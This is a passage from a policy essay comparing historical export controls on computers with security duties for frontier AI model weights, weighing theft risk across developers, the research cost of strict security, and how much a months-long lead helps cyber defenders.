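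Attaching the duty to the company would avoid some of these problems. Ball recommends this for AI regulation in general, since developers now update some models almost weekly. It suits security especially well, because the same secure facility can protect successive models. Officials would still need to determine which companies are near the frontier, but a mistake of a few months would matter less.

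### Where the comparison breaks down

An export control on computers could succeed in part. If the rules stopped nine out of ten machines from reaching weapons laboratories, the laboratories had a tenth of the computing power they wanted. Weights do not work that way, since one stolen copy can supply every computer the thief owns. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each has a one in ten chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

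1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Four well-protected companies cannot make up for a fifth with poor security.

The owners' motives also differ. Computer makers wanted to sell abroad, whereas developers of closed models want to keep their weights. They may still resist strict security, because they would pay for all of it but suffer only part of the harm from a theft. Companies that publish their weights are the closest counterparts to the computer exporters, but security rules would not affect them.

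Export limits also had a visible price in lost sales, whereas security can slow a developer's research without anyone being able to measure it. If strict security slowed progress by 10 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, a developer would make 1.2 months less progress each year, using up two fifths of a three-month lead. Security that was too strict could therefore erase the lead it was meant to protect.

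Lewis's objection that a country has a reason to make what it cannot buy is weaker for weights than for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might cut off its signal helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to develop their own systems. But a developer can guard its weights and still sell foreigners access to the model, so guarding weights by itself gives foreigners much less reason to build a substitute. The order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users, was much closer to the old export bans.

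### What a delay of a few months is worth

One reading of the record is that general limits soon end up controlling the wrong things. Lewis concludes that export controls can make an opponent's programmes costlier and its products worse, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage or make up for the damage to its own industry. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that static technical thresholds quickly fall out of step with the market and need repeated adjustment. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* makes a similar case about AI, arguing that open-weight models have overtaken the debate about keeping powerful hacking abilities in safe hands. The history of the MTOPS limit supports this reading, since the limit kept rising without agreement on what harm it prevented.

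On the other reading, even a short delay at the frontier is worth having. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have similar ones. For example, according to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. The theft of Mythos Preview's weights in April could have deprived them of most of that time.

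Defenders must still fix a flaw after finding it, however, and in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment the attacks were developed from the fixes before users had received them. How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can get done during it. In 2000 the Defense Department did not tell GAO how it would counter the spread of fast computers, but defenders in 2026 at least knew how to use their five-month delay.

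These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Lewis and the Asia Society object mainly to fixed numbers and sales bans, while the case for delay concerns the newest models at any given time. The two sides still disagree about whether security good enough to stop a leading state is worth its cost if the delay is only three to seven months for each model. The answer depends partly on what frontier models are used for. If they mainly help to find software flaws, the delay is worth as much as the repairs defenders make in the meantime. If they also speed up AI research, a stolen model could help a rival improve faster, and the loss could be much greater than a few months.
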